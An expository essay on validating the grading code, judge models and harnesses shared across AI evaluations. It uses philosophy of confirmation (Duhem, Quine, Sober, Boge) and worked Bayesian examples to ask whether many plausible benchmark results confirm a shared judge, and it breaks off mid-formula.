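# Validating the grading code, judge models and benchmark infrastructure that many AI evaluations share

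## What evaluations share, and what it means to validate it

An AI evaluation tests a model using a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers, customers and regulators use them to compare models or decide whether one is fit for a given job. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so many models can take the same test. MMLU, one of the best known, contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

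Few evaluators build all of this themselves. They typically take the questions from one project and the software from another, and they may use a third party's language model to mark the answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the number of software packages for running such tests at just over two dozen. A mistake in one popular package can therefore distort hundreds of scores. A package's popularity can also lead people to trust it, because they assume someone would already have noticed a mistake.

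A scoring component is any reusable part that turns a model's output into a score. The term covers grading code, answer keys, test items, language models that mark answers, and the harness (the software that runs the model on the items, calls the grader and reports the scores).

### From one output to a published score

Three harnesses come up often. EleutherAI maintains lm-eval-harness. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describes it as a library for running any benchmark on any model and reports that naming a task and a library version has become a de facto standard for stating how one ran a test. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built HELM, which entered maintenance mode in June 2026. Its documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists ten papers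 that used it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Meridian Labs built Inspect, and the institute's *Inspect* guide advertises over 200 ready-made evaluations.

For the *HELM Capabilities* leaderboard, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) ran 22 models on five benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One GPQA question describes two quantum states with different lifetimes and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. Anyone who runs GPQA normally uses the same questions and answer key, whatever the harness, so if the key has the wrong answer to a question, every model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

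The harness then wraps the item in a prompt and sends it to the model. People reuse prompts too, sometimes across tests. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had no official prompt for the step-by-step answering that Xu and colleagues wanted, so they used GPQA's. The choice of prompt can change scores substantially. Biderman and colleagues tried two common prompt styles on a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first and 72.4% with the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Differences between harnesses can have as large an effect. Batzner and colleagues cite two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, that differed because of the harness.

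The model's reply is usually a paragraph or more of reasoning, and code has to find the answer in it, a step called answer extraction. GPQA's prompt contains the instruction to finish with "The correct answer is (insert answer here)", and the benchmark's official code searches for that sentence with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The pattern missed answers when models put the letter in bold or added words after it, and Xu and colleagues had to rewrite it. Inspect's pattern-matching scorer can miss answers in the same way. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* page, a reply that does not match the pattern counts as incorrect and contributes zero, although the log records the reason.

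The next component, the grader, decides whether or how well the output meets the task. For GPQA, the grader is a line of code that compares two letters. Free-form answers are harder to grade because the same idea can be worded in many ways, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. Many evaluators nonetheless use a language model as the grader, known as a judge model. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether an answer was equivalent to the reference answer. The judging prompt came from *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a separate suite built to test models for risks such as violence and fraud.

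Inspect includes a judge of this kind that anyone can use, with a default prompt and a default pattern for reading the verdict. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* page, if the user doesn't name a judge model, Inspect defaults to the model under evaluation. Two teams may then report that they used the same scorer even though each tested model graded its own answers.

The last step, aggregation, turns verdicts into a number. MMLU's official script averages over all questions, but some people average the 57 subject scores instead, and Biderman and colleagues say this shifts results by several percentage points. Harnesses also differ in how they handle unreadable judge output. Xu and colleagues found that HELM often marked a good answer as bad in such cases, which is one reason they used several judges. Inspect leaves the sample out of the average. Such small choices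 can decide a ranking. The top two models on the first HELM Capabilities leaderboard had mean scores of 0.679 and 0.674 over five benchmarks, so a fault that lowered the leader's score by three points on a single benchmark would have put it second.

### Three kinds of fault

The simplest kind is a coding fault, where the code does not do what its author meant. For example, the GPQA pattern was meant to extract the letter the model had chosen, but it failed on letters in bold. Anyone can expose a fault like this by running the code on an output whose correct reading is obvious, but somebody has to think of doing so, because the fault may not cause a crash. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, observes that such faults can appear as small shifts in a score instead.

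A grader can also give a wrong verdict when all the code works. Omni-MATH's original judging prompt was long and full of examples. When the tested model's answer was also long, the judge tended to hallucinate about what the answer contained, so it marked some answers wrongly. Xu and colleagues learned this from human evaluation of trial results, and it was their main reason for borrowing the safety prompt. No software test would have caught the problem, because the request was still sent and a verdict was still returned.

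Repeating an evaluation is a weak check for faults in its grading code or judge model. IBM Research reports that when the Every Eval Ever team re-ran models on HELM tasks, the results mostly matched the official records, and that the team traced the mismatches to defects in procedure. This is evidence that people can repeat the procedure. But a rerun also repeats consistent grading errors, such as those from a pattern that misses answer letters in bold or a judge model with a steady bias.

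The remaining kind is an unsupported conclusion, where the verdicts are correct but do not show what people take them to show. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% on the easier ARC questions when it had to complete the question with the text of the answer. With lettered options it scored 26.5%, about what guessing would yield. The grader may have marked every reply correctly in the second case, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model lacks knowledge of school science. Biderman and colleagues looked at its replies and found that it was failing to follow the format. They add that if the lettered format had been standard, researchers might well have decided that the model's training data was worthless. Testing specialists treat this as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure.

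Validating a scoring component means producing evidence that it is free enough of these faults to support the conclusion someone wants to draw. For example, a judge that is wrong one time in ten may be good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but useless for separating two models half a point apart.

### The observed pass rate

Two numbers describe how often a grader is wrong. Sensitivity (s) is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, and specificity (c) is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. Both depend on a standard of correctness separate from the grader. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement as that standard and assumes that a fixed protocol settles any disagreement among the humans.

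Let t be the true rate, the share of a model's outputs that really are correct. Passes come from two places. Correct outputs make up a share t of the total, and the grader passes a fraction s of them, which contributes t·s. Incorrect outputs make up 1 − t, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction 1 − c of those. Adding the two gives the pass rate that the evaluator sees:

observed = t·s + (1 − t)(1 − c)

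Suppose a judge has s = 0.95 and c = 0.90, and the model it grades is right half the time (t = 0.50). Out of 1,000 outputs, 500 are correct, and the judge passes 475 of them. It also passes 50 of the 500 incorrect ones. The published score is 525 out of 1,000, or 0.525, which is 2.5 percentage points too high.

The error depends on the model's true rate t, so subtracting a constant from every score would not correct it. Lee and colleagues rearrange the formula as (s + c − 1)t + (1 − c), which is a straight line in t. For this judge, the line runs from 0.10 for a model that gets everything wrong to 0.95 for one that gets everything right. The score equals the true rate at t = 2/3 and is too high below that point and too low above it. A model with a true rate of 0.20 scores 0.27, for example, and one with a true rate of 0.90 scores 0.865. The judge also shrinks differences between models, so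 a true gap of ten points appears as 8.5.

If s and c are known, the formula runs backwards:

t = (observed + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With the numbers above, dividing 0.425 by 0.85 gives back 0.50. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires measuring s and c on outputs with trusted labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a comparison of peer reviews, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sorted pairs from different reviewers into similar and not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar ones (s = 0.871) and 91 of the 94 others (c = 0.968). The paper then uses these two figures to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and lists as a limitation the assumption that both figures hold throughout.

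That assumption can fail between models as easily as between items. Suppose a second model is right 48% of the time but writes more convincing wrong answers, so the same judge catches only 80% of them. Its observed score is 0.560, higher than the 0.525 of the model that is right 50% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this kind of failure and warns that correcting both scores with one shared pair of figures can then leave the comparison biased, or even put the wrong model ahead.

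We can also infer very little about a judge from a single score. A judge with s = 0.80 and c = 0.75 has error rates of 20% and 25%, compared with 5% and 10% for the judge above, yet both produce an observed score of exactly 0.525 for the model with a true rate of 0.50.

### One judge, twenty benchmarks

Suppose one judge model, with one prompt, scores twenty benchmarks covering tasks such as mathematics, medical advice, document summaries and refusals of harmful requests. All twenty sets of results look plausible. Newer models mostly beat older ones, no model scores zero or a hundred, and the scores are close to other groups' published figures where those exist. Nobody has compared the judge's verdicts with verdicts reached in some other way. Do these results amount to twenty tests of the judge?

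One answer is roughly yes. Each result depended on the judge as well as on the tested models, so a bad judge had twenty chances to produce something absurd. A judge that passed everything, the extreme case that Lee and colleagues mention, would have given every model a perfect score and been caught quickly. On this view, each success adds evidence that the judge is sound. The variety of the benchmarks strengthens that evidence, because it is hard to see how such different tests could all give sensible results without a sound judge. Pooled confirmation means counting the results of every evaluation that uses a component as evidence that the component is sound. It descends from confirmation holism, a respected view in philosophy of science that evidence bears on a whole set of claims together and never on one alone.

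The other answer is that the judge has not been tested at all, because the evaluators were testing models and took the judge for granted. The values s and c describe a judge's performance on a particular kind of output, so good performance on short factual answers is little evidence of good performance on long proofs. A plausible result of 0.525 is also as compatible with the poor judge as with the good one. On this view, the judge needs separate validation, which means a check for one particular use with evidence gathered for that use. A use is one application of a component, with its own items, tested models, settings and intended conclusion, so the twenty benchmarks are at least twenty uses.

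Which answer is right depends on whether a bad judge would have made the results look wrong. If its errors would have visibly spoiled at least some of the twenty, good-looking results are evidence that the judge works, but they are hardly any evidence if the errors would have gone unnoticed in all of them.

Official advice draws on both ideas. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide, written for outside evaluators on behalf of ten governments and similar bodies, including those of the United States, Japan and Kenya, recommends checking a judge's outputs against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is close to pooled confirmation, although it is meant to catch a badly served model rather than a bad judge. Comparing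 published scores takes almost no effort, but human labelling takes much more. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a judge at s = 0.9 and c = 0.7, it takes about 200 labelled outputs to estimate a model's true rate to within an interval less than ten points wide. Twenty benchmarks at that rate would need some 4,000 labels, and the labelling would have to be repeated whenever a newer model replaced the judge.

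## Whether a successful whole confirms the part it shares with others

If it is sound to count twenty plausible sets of results in a judge's favour, doing so would save most of that labelling. The question goes back to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist who also wrote on the history and philosophy of science. He argued in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a physical hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction from it, a physicist has to add claims about the instruments, the surroundings and much of the rest of physics, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

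The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Duhem's example of an experiment by the physicist Foucault. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's result went against the particle theory. Duhem argued that the result showed only that at least one of the propositions Newton and his successors had relied on was false, and that physicists could have kept the claim that light consists of particles by changing another proposition. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* adds that Foucault saw only a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. He needed assumptions about his apparatus to infer anything about the speed of light from those spots.

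An AI evaluation has the same structure. The claim that one model is better at mathematics than another implies a higher score only if we also assume that the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. That assumption is auxiliary, so a disappointing score may be due to either the model or the grader.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all knowledge in 1951. He described a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, with mathematics and logic near the middle. When experience conflicts with the web, we can restore the fit by changing almost any belief, if we adjust enough others. Quine wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science", but later called this needlessly strong. Most readers think he retreated to a more moderate view, but Verhaegh disputes this in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*. The disagreement matters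 little for evaluations, because any group of claims that implies a test score, however small, must include one about the grader.

### Two forms of holism

Duhem and Quine wrote mostly about failed predictions, whereas pooled confirmation needs a claim about successful ones. Morrison, in the survey *Evidential Holism*, distinguishes the claim that only groups of statements make predictions from the claim that only groups gain support when predictions come true. Getting from the first claim to the second requires assuming that whatever makes a prediction is exactly what the result confirms. Morrison reports that most theories of confirmation reject this assumption, although it sounds natural.

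In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), the philosopher Elliott Sober divides confirmation holism into two forms. According to nondistributive holism, evidence supports or undermines only a whole conjunction of claims, never any claim within it. According to distributive holism, evidence does bear on the individual claims, but it must affect them all alike. Sober writes that "alike" may mean that the evidence changes the support for every claim in the same direction or, more ambitiously, by the same amount.

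The nondistributive form doesn't help validate a judge model. If support for a conjunction never reaches its parts, twenty good results confirm twenty conjunctions without adding any support for the judge. Pooled confirmation needs at least the weaker distributive form. Quine's position doesn't rule this out, since, according to Morrison, he was content for scientists to use probability and statistics to assess single statements.

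The case for pooling then runs as follows:

1. A claim about a model implies a particular result only together with the claim that the grader is sound.
2. When the expected result appears, it confirms the two claims taken together.
3. Whatever confirms the two claims together also confirms each of them.
4. Every evaluation that uses the grader relies on the claim that the grader is sound.
5. So the grader gains confirmation from every evaluation that gives an expected result.

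Duhem's argument supplies the first premise, and the fourth is true of any shared component. The weak step is the inference from support for a pair of claims to support for each claim. Evidence can support the pair without supporting each claim, which is easy to miss because if the pair is true, each claim must be true. If you draw a card from a full pack and learn only that it is an ace, the probability that it is the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/4, but the probability that it is a spade stays at 1/4.

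### A good result that leaves the judge where it was

The same thing can happen in an evaluation. Suppose a laboratory has a new model and expects it to outscore the old one. Before the test, the evaluators think there is a 50% chance that the new model really is better and a 60% chance that their judge model is sound, and they treat the two questions as unrelated. With a sound judge, the new model would score higher 90% of the time if it is better and 10% of the time if it isn't. An unsound judge responds to writing style, which in this example has nothing to do with correctness, so the new model scores higher half the time either way. Over 1,000 imagined launches, the numbers come out like this:

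| Situation | Launches | New model scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Better model, sound judge | 300 | 270 |
| No better, sound judge | 300 | 30 |
| Better model, unsound judge | 200 | 100 |
| No better, unsound judge | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

Now suppose the new model does score higher, as expected. That leaves 500 launches. The model is better and the judge is sound in 270 of them, so the probability that both claims are true has risen from 30% to 54%. The probability that the model is better has risen from 50% to 74%. But the judge is sound in 300 of the 500, or 60%, which is the probability the evaluators assigned before they ran anything. The result therefore confirms the two claims taken together, but it supports only the claim about the model.

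The expected result can even make the judge less likely to be sound. Suppose newer models tend to write in the style that an unsound judge likes, so that such a judge puts the new model ahead 80% of the time. The expected result then appears in 620 launches, and the judge is sound in 300 of those, or 48%. The probability of the pair still rises from 30% to about 44%, but anyone who became more confident in the judge because of that rise would be mistaken, since their confidence in it should fall.

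Prior knowledge of the models would make the result stronger evidence that the judge is sound. If the evaluators were already 90% sure that the new model was better, and an unsound judge was again a coin toss, the same result would raise the probability of a sound judge from 60% to 71%, because they would in effect be checking the judge against an answer they mostly knew. In general, an expected result supports a grader only if the result was more likely with a sound grader than with an unsound one.

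Good results can also raise confidence in the pair only so far, because a conjunction can never be more probable than its least probable member. In *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025), Boge uses this fact to argue against the idea that evidence can make us confident of a whole theory while leaving some part of it no more probable than before. In the example, if the probability that the judge is sound stays at 60%, no run of results can raise the probability of "the new model is better and the judge is sound" above 60%.

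### What a positive test reveals about the test

The percentages above are invented, and Sober objects to settling Duhem's problem with such numbers because someone who began with different degrees of belief would reach a different verdict, and often nothing shows that one starting point is better. His own counterexample uses only likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the observation if a given hypothesis is true. An observation favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable, and the ratio of their likelihoods measures how strongly.

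Two companies, one in Madison and one in Middleton, have developed tuberculosis tests. Each has tried its test on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to have it.

| Positive results among | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with tuberculosis | 997 | 990 |
| 1,000 people without tuberculosis | 2 | 5 |

A man called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis. We don't know whether he is ill or which kit the clinic used. The result favours disease over no disease by 997 to 2 if it was the Madison kit, and by 990 to 5 if it was the Middleton kit. Either way, the result is strong evidence that Newman has tuberculosis.

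The same result is very poor evidence about the kit. If Newman is ill, it favours Madison over Middleton, but only by 997 to 990. If he is healthy, it favours Middleton by 5 to 2. We don't know whether he is ill, which is why he was tested. Sober concludes that unless we can at least assign a probability to his being ill, the result is no evidence about where the kit came from. Since holism is a claim about every case, he takes this case to refute it.

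He then changes only the Middleton kit's false positive rate, from five per thousand to one. A positive result now favours the Madison kit whether or not Newman is ill, so the evidence bears on both the disease and the kit. But the ratio for the disease is about 500 to 1 or better, whichever kit the clinic used, while the ratio for the kit is never more than 2 to 1. This rules out the version of distributive holism on which every part gains equally, but not the possibility that all the parts sometimes gain something.

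Sober's reasoning applies to graders in the same form. Of the two judges that produced the same score of 0.525, one has sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.90, and the other has 0.80 and 0.75. A pass from the better judge favours "this answer is correct" by 9.5 to 1, and a pass from the worse one favours it by 3.2 to 1. As evidence about which judge marked the answer, a single pass favours the better one by about 1.2 to 1 if the answer is correct and the worse one by 2.5 to 1 if it is not. An evaluator who does not know whether the answer is correct therefore cannot tell which judge the pass favours.

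Both of Sober's kits work well, however, so his example does not cover a broken one. A third, broken kit might come out positive for one person in a thousand, ill or healthy. Newman's positive result would then count against the broken kit whether or not he is ill, favouring the Madison kit over it by 997 to 1 if he is and by 2 to 1 if he isn't. Sober stresses that how evidence bears on a conjunction depends on which alternatives are being considered. Similarly, twenty plausible sets of scores can rule out a judge that passes everything without distinguishing a good judge from a mediocre one.

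In practice a clinic knows which kit it bought, but the figures 997 and 2 may not be quite right, because they are estimates from 2,000 people. Sober asks how Newman's result changes them. If he is ill, the estimated rate of positives among the ill becomes 998 out of 1,001. If he is healthy, the rate among the healthy becomes 3 out of 1,001. Either change is tiny, and we cannot tell which one to make. Newman's result would have mattered more if the company had calibrated its kit on 20 people, so using an instrument can improve the estimates most when it has been tested least. Even then, somebody would have to find out whether he is ill.

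Galileo tested his telescope before relying on it, which is the order that Sober recommends. He first pointed it at ships' flags and inscriptions on distant buildings, where he could check his readings by other means. Then he turned it on Jupiter. His observations gave strong evidence that Jupiter has moons, but little or no evidence about the telescope. An ordinary benchmark run resembles observing Jupiter, because nobody has an independent record of which answers deserved to pass.

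Holism is still sometimes right. Sober describes cases in which two quite different pairs of claims predict the observation equally well, so the evidence can't separate them. In his example of Descartes's demon, either there is a printed page in front of me and my senses work, or there is a salami and a demon makes salamis look like pages. The same problem would arise if a benchmark's code might have swapped the labels for pass and fail. A score of 80% would fit a model that gets 80% right under sound code and a model that gets 20% right under swapped code equally well. Sober thinks such cases are very much the exception in science. Milder versions seem more likely in evaluation, because a lenient judge and a capable model both raise the score. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs something besides the result, such as a test on a model already known to be weak.

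### What every rival has in common

Sober had made a related objection years earlier to the indispensability argument about mathematics, which is credited to Quine and Hilary Putnam. In Morrison's account, the first step is that scientists need a whole body of theory, including mathematics, to make testable predictions. The second is that successful tests confirm the whole body, mathematics as well as physics. The conclusion is that, because scientific theories are committed to numbers as well as electrons, we have as much reason to believe in numbers as in electrons. The first two steps become the argument for pooled confirmation if "the judge model" replaces "mathematics".

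In *Mathematics and Indispensability* (1993), Sober answered that a test compares rival hypotheses. If all the rivals use the same arithmetic, the winner will include it whichever one wins, so the observations don't test what the rivals share. He also argued that since scientists don't count a theory's failure against the mathematics it uses, they shouldn't count a theory's success as evidence for the mathematics.

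The first complaint fits a leaderboard closely. When one judge scores 22 models, "model A is the best" and "model B is the best" both assume the judge is reliable, so the scores can separate these claims without testing the judge. But the comparison with arithmetic is imperfect, because evaluators could use another judge model, a different prompt or a panel of human experts to mark the same outputs and look at where the verdicts differ. In his later paper, Sober writes that when scientists formulate alternatives to one claim and none to another, the second goes untested "by default". A judge model goes untested because nobody has run the available alternatives, whereas arithmetic may go untested because nobody has a serious alternative to it.

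His example of a default is the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory and a list of seven planets predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed there was an eighth planet, and calculated where it should be. Astronomers found it in 1846. The observations had tested whether there were seven planets or eight, and both hypotheses assumed Newton's theory. Astronomers then tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. The oddity was eventually explained by Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's. Newton's theory was therefore false, even though it had been used to predict Neptune successfully.

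Colyvan (1999), in *Contrastive Empiricism and Indispensability*, defends the indispensability argument against Sober's objection that science does not test mathematics in the way it tests plainly empirical claims. Whatever one concludes about mathematics, ordinary programming suggests an answer to the complaint about blame. When a program gives the wrong output, the programmer looks for the bug in the program and normally leaves the programming language alone, but it would be odd to say that the language deserves no credit when programs work. The programmer has good reason to suspect the program first, since a fault in the language would probably have shown up in other people's programs too. A component may therefore rarely be blamed because wide use has already tested it.

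How far this supports trusting a grader depends on the kind of fault. Programmers usually know roughly what their programs should do, and a serious fault in a popular language would break many of them in ways their users would notice. Some faults in grading code would also be easy to notice. If a harness crashed on every long answer, its users would soon complain, so a year of heavy use without complaints would be reasonable evidence that it doesn't. But if a judge model slightly overrates confident answers, its scores look ordinary, and users have no true scores to compare them with. We'd therefore expect long use without complaints whether or not the judge had this fault.

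Sober's point about blame is harder to apply to graders, because evaluators do sometimes blame them. Xu and colleagues rewrote the GPQA answer-matching code after finding that it missed answers. So graders, unlike arithmetic, are not exempt from blame, and in principle successful results can confirm them too. But the blame may be selective. A team that sees a strong model come last will probably read the transcripts and may find a fault in the grader, but it has less reason to look when the models rank as expected. If only surprising results prompt an inspection, unsurprising ones are weak evidence that the grader works, since a faulty grader that happened to give the expected order would also have escaped inspection.

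### Rivals that lack the part

Boge asks what conditions a part must meet for the success of the whole to confirm it. He takes two conditions from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz and adds one. All three are necessary, but he does not claim that they are sufficient. First, the rest of the theory must not make the evidence just as probable without the part. Second, the part must not have been adjusted to fit the data in a way that could have fitted any other data equally well. A team that keeps rewriting its judging prompt until the ranking looks right violates this second condition, because it could have reached some other expected ranking by the same method.

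Boge's own condition is that no rival theory without the part gains at least as much support from the same evidence. One of his examples is phlogiston, which chemists once believed burning things gave off. Joseph Priestley's experiments seemed to support it, but in retrospect they supported combustion by oxygen at least as well, so they should not have counted in favor of phlogiston. Boge thinks theories of any generality usually have such rivals, often ones nobody has thought of yet.

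Suppose a judge model rewards length regardless of correctness, and better models happen to write longer answers. The judge would then produce the same ranking as a sound one. Until someone rules out this explanation, the ranking may still be right, but it doesn't support the claim that the judge can identify correct answers.

Defenders of pooling can point out that the judge has done well on twenty benchmarks, not one. Some philosophers argue similarly that we should believe the parts of a scientific theory that survive when a successor replaces it. Maxwell's equations, for example, kept their form when physicists moved from classical fields to quantum ones. Boge replies that the equations yield no predictions until someone says what kind of thing the fields are, and the two theories disagree about that. The evidence for each theory therefore supports the equations only as part of that theory.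 The remaining evidence is that the equations appear in both theories. Boge calls this meta-empirical evidence, because it is a fact about the course of research and not a measurement of anything electromagnetic.

One possible rule is that the evidence for two confirmed theories also supports any part they share. Boge proves that, on fairly modest assumptions, anyone who accepts this rule is already treating the part's recurrence as evidence. He doubts that recurrence bears on truth as experiments do. He recommends saying that scientists accept the equations, meaning they rely on them in their work, without counting the equations' survival as a reason to think them true.

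Boge's distinction between acceptance and confirmation is useful for evaluations. A harness may appear in hundreds of papers because it is free, well documented and already installed. Those are good reasons to use it, and sharing a harness makes results easier to compare. But these reasons would hold equally well if the harness had an unnoticed fault. Wide use is evidence that a harness is sound only to the extent that users could have discovered faults and would have complained or switched to another harness if they had.

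Boge's pessimism applies only partly to graders. His argument concerns claims that nobody can test apart from the theory that contains them, such as the bare claim that electromagnetic fields exist. Anyone can test a grader separately by giving it an answer known to be wrong and seeing whether the grader accepts it. Boge also mentions a traditional way to gain evidence about an auxiliary assumption, which is to pair it with different hypotheses. He says this is no use against his version of holism, which is about the parts of a single theory and does not involve auxiliary assumptions. But graders are auxiliary assumptions, and twenty benchmarks pair the judge with twenty different sets of claims.

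Whether the pairing helps depends on which faults the benchmarks would reveal. A judge that rewards length could rank models sensibly on essays, where better models may well write more. On a benchmark with one-word answers, the answers would barely differ in length, so the judge's scores would look like noise. A plausible ranking there would be evidence against the length explanation, while a plausible ranking on another set of essays would not. But a judge that accepts whatever the tested model states with confidence could produce plausible rankings on both benchmarks. Several expected results can therefore support a judge more than one does, but only if a bad judge would be unlikely to produce them all. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have put this condition into a probability model.

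## What many expected results say about one grader

Their model is easier to follow after a simpler calculation with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a grader is either sound or faulty, and the evaluators predict each result before they see it. They might predict, for example, that a company's new model will outscore its old one. A result is expected if it matches the prediction. An expected result has probability x if the grader is sound and y if it is faulty. The evaluators may be wrong about the models, so x is below 1.

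The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the grader is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty. Each expected result multiplies the odds by x/y, so after N of them:

odds after = odds before × (x/y)^N

Suppose the evaluators start at even odds, x is 0.9, and all ten of their results are expected. What they should then think of the grader depends on y:

| y | x/y | Odds after ten results | Probability that the grader is sound |
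|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 357 to 1 | 0.997 |
| 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.77 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

In the top row, a faulty grader ranks models no better than a coin toss. It would almost never produce ten expected rankings in a row, so evaluators who get them can be nearly certain that their grader is sound. In the middle row, a faulty grader usually gives expected results, so ten of them raise the probability that the grader is sound only a little, and it would take 39 to bring it to 0.90. In the bottom row, the fault doesn't affect how often the results look right, so even a thousand expected results would leave the probability at 0.50.

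An unexpected result can change the odds much more than an expected one. It multiplies them by (1 − x)/(1 − y), which in the middle row is 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, enough to cancel about seven expected results. A team that leaves one benchmark with an unexpected result out of its write-up may therefore be withholding as much evidence about its judge as seven benchmarks with expected results provide.

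The even starting odds are invented, which was Sober's objection to such calculations, but the multiplier doesn't depend on them. People who agree on x and y should multiply their odds by the same number, whatever odds they start from.

In a known-answer check, by contrast, the evaluators run the grader on outputs whose correct verdicts they settled without it. Given ten answers known to be wrong, a sound grader rejects all ten, while a faulty one that would pass 20% of wrong answers rejects all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If the grader does reject all ten, the odds that it is sound rise from even to about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 0.90. These ten answers shift the odds as much as 39 benchmark results with y = 0.85. If even a sound grader rejects only 95% of wrong answers, the probability that the grader is sound is 0.85 instead of 0.90. The set also needs some correct answers,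 since a grader that rejected everything would also reject all the wrong ones.

Mayo (2004) sets a similar standard in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*. On her account, a test indicates that an error is absent only if it would very probably have detected the error had it existed. The ten wrong answers come fairly close to meeting this standard, because they would have exposed the faulty grader 89% of the time. Benchmark results with y equal to x can't meet it, however many there are.

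The odds formula assumes that the results are independent given the grader's state, meaning that once we know whether the grader is sound or faulty, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the next. This assumption can easily fail, because "faulty" covers many different faults. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the grader is sound, a 25% chance that it has a conspicuous fault with y = 0.5, and a 25% chance that it has an inconspicuous one with y = 0.9. Using the average y of 0.7, the formula gives a probability of 0.93 that the grader is sound after ten expected results, but the right answer is 0.67. The ten results all but rule out the conspicuous fault, but a grader with the inconspicuous fault produces expected results as often as a sound one, so the sound grader remains only twice as probable. More results of the same kind would never raise its probability above two thirds.

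### Instruments that answer at random

So far the evaluators' beliefs about the models have been implicit in x. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, treat such beliefs separately, so that one calculation covers both the hypothesis under test and the instrument. A scientist in their model cannot directly observe whether the hypothesis is true. Instead, she uses an instrument to check for a consequence, which is something more likely to hold if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

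In an evaluation, the hypothesis might be that a new model is better at mathematics than an old one. The consequence would be that it gives more correct answers on a particular benchmark, the instrument would be a judge model, and a positive report would be a higher score for the new model. The calculation needs five numbers:

- h is the probability, before any testing, that the hypothesis is true.
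- p and q are the probabilities of the consequence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, with p greater than q.
- r is the probability that the instrument is reliable.
- a is the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report.

A reliable instrument gives a positive report when the consequence holds and a negative one when it doesn't. An unreliable instrument answers at random, with the same probability a of a positive report whatever the facts are. After one positive report, the probability of the hypothesis is:

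h[pr + a(1 − r)] / ([hp + (1 − h)q]r + a(1 − r))

If h, r and a are all 1/2, p is 3/4 and q is 1/4, a positive report raises confidence in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.625. Confidence in the instrument doesn't change, because a reliable instrument gives a positive report with probability hp + (1 − h)q, an unreliable one does so with probability a, and both equal 0.50 here. These two probabilities are the x and y of the odds formula.

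Now suppose the scientist wants a second report on the same consequence. She can use the same instrument again, or a second one that has the same r and a but fails independently of the first. Bovens and Hartmann prove that another positive report raises belief in the hypothesis either way. Two instruments raise it more than one exactly when:

2(1 − r)(1 − a) < 1

This is true whenever r or a is at least one half. When both are low, using the same instrument twice can be better. In one of their examples, r and a are 0.2, h is 0.5, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, which makes the left side 1.28. Two positive reports from one instrument raise belief in the hypothesis to 0.80, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 0.77. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so getting two raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 0.20 to 0.76. With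 two instruments, the probability that each is reliable rises only to 0.46.

This result conflicts with the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Landes (2021) cites classical treatments of the thesis by Keynes, Carnap and Hempel, among others. Anyone who trusts a judge more after it has worked on twenty different benchmarks than after it has worked on twenty similar ones is relying on something like this thesis.

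When one judge scores two benchmarks, there is one instrument and there are two consequences. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report then lowers belief in the hypothesis whenever the following expression is negative:

r·p·q + (1 − r)·a·(p + q − a)

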